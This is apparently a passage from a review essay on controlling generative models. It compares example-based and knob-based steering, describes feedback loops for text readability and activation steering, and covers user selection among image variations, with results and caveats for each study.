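Yue and Vance arranged the requested number of objects in a grid, added noise to the image, and had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium start generating from it. People found the requested count in 59% of the resulting images, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. The images also tended to keep the grid's count when the prompt named a different number. They keep the grid's layout too, so a user who wants the count has to accept the layout.

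Rajendran (2026), in *The Steering Budget*, tries to predict when examples will work better than "knobs", such as a guidance scale or a property tag. The method sorts the training data into classes and splits the variance of a property in two:

total variance = variance within classes + variance between class averages.

The variance in brightness across photographs in 1,000 classes is 0.0181, of which 0.0151 is within classes and 0.0030 is between them. A knob makes some outputs of a class more likely than others, while examples determine which classes the outputs come from. If both depart equally far from the original mix, the theoretical limit on how far examples can move the average, divided by the limit for a knob, is the square root of the between-class variance over the within-class variance. For brightness this is √(0.0030/0.0151), or 0.45, so the knob has the higher limit. For how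 well an image matches "a photo of an animal", it is 1.6, so examples have the higher limit.

The experimental results matched these predictions. The table shows how far choosing classes moved the average, relative to the strongest control Rajendran could build for images.

| Property | Share of variance between classes | Classes relative to knob |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 17% | 0.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 27% | 0.41 |
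| Vehicle content | 57% | 3.0 |
| Animal content | 72% | 2.9 |

A second test compared two ways to shift the average band gap, an electrical property, of crystal structures generated by a model. Choosing which chemical compositions to draw from shifted it 26 times as far as generating twelve candidates of a fixed composition and keeping the best.

However, the examples here serve only to determine which classes a batch comes from. Part of the result also holds by definition, because Rajendran counts any control that moves outputs into another class as a form of showing. On brightness and aesthetics, the strongest control won by moving outputs into another class.

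One test measured what share of generated images were clearly both an animal and a natural scene. When the user asked for animals, 14.5% were. When the program drew every image from the single best class it had found, 66.5% were. The experiment is good evidence that choosing the right request can matter more than turning up a control. It is weaker evidence that examples convey something words cannot, because a user who knows the best class can ask for it by name. It also measures the average of a batch, while many users want one particular image.

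In the formality test, the examples instead gave the model the scorer's scale. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with five examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the feedback gave wider coverage, so which method works better depends on the model.

### Feedback that can reject a change

In the formality test, each new story written after feedback replaced the last, even if it was further from the target. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, use a loop that can reject a change. They asked commercial language models for reading passages at five levels of difficulty, each defined as a range of US school grades. With a single prompt, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash produced passages within the requested range in 21% to 32% of cases.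 Their passages were about 2 to 3 grades too easy at the two lowest levels and 9 to 12 grades too hard at the two highest.

The loop starts with an existing passage and repeats four steps up to five times:

1. A program calculates the grade as the average of four readability formulas.
2. If the grade is outside the range, the program asks the model to replace words, restructure sentences, or both.
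3. The program checks that the new version keeps enough of the original names, numbers and keywords.
4. If it does, and the grade is now in the range or closer to it, the program keeps the new version. Otherwise it discards that version and tries another kind of edit.

With this loop, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the range in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, after fewer than two rounds on average. The comparison is not quite even, because the single prompts required writing a passage from scratch. The program also guides revisions with the same formulas that define success, and no readers judged whether the passages were actually easier or harder. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an edit changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass the content check.

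Feedback can also act inside the model. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a method that estimates a quality, such as negativity, from the activations at each layer. The method intervenes only when the estimate is outside the range the user allows, making the smallest change to the activations that brings the estimate back to the nearest limit. If the allowed range is 0.2 to 0.4 and the estimate is 0.7, it lowers the estimate by 0.3, whereas an ordinary steering vector makes the same size of change whatever the estimate is.

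In the cited experiments, the method made Llama-3-8B's text less negative while keeping it natural, and slowed the robot policy π0.5 without lowering its success rate. The method directly controls only an estimate, so the result depends on how well that estimate reflects the finished text or movement.

### Choosing among suggested images

Vafa and colleagues also tested a method in which the user writes only one prompt. The program then slightly changes the starting noise and the model's encoding of the prompt to produce two variations of the image. The user picks one or keeps the current image, and the process repeats. In an improved version, reinforcement learning sets the size of the changes based on the round and whether the user accepted the last suggestion. The training uses simulated users who always pick the image closest to their goal.

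In a study with 500 participants, the goals were either ordinary images or abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows the average gain in similarity to the goal from the first image to the last, followed by how often the last image was closer to the goal than the first.

| Method | Ordinary images | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025, 55% | 0.029, 56% |
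| Choosing among random variations | 0.040, 62% | 0.053, 67% |
| Choosing among learned variations | 0.053, 74% | 0.072, 71% |

Learned variations produced more than twice the gain that rewriting the prompt did. Some of this advantage may come from the test's rules, since participants who chose images could keep a good one, while those who wrote prompts ended with whatever the last prompt produced. The study also used DreamSim both to train the method and to measure its success. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small, old model, because the method needs access to a model's internal values.

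Options can also help users find out what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) replaces some of the prompt rewording with visual questions about details the user may have overlooked. In a user study, participants rated how well the images matched their intention more than one point higher with the questions than without them.

Some mismatches remained even with the questions, and the paper suggests that the image models may be the cause. One participant concluded that the image they had in mind "seemed to be impossible to be created". Unlike in the reproduction test, nobody knows whether the model can make this image, so a user in that position cannot tell a producibility gap from a steerability gap.
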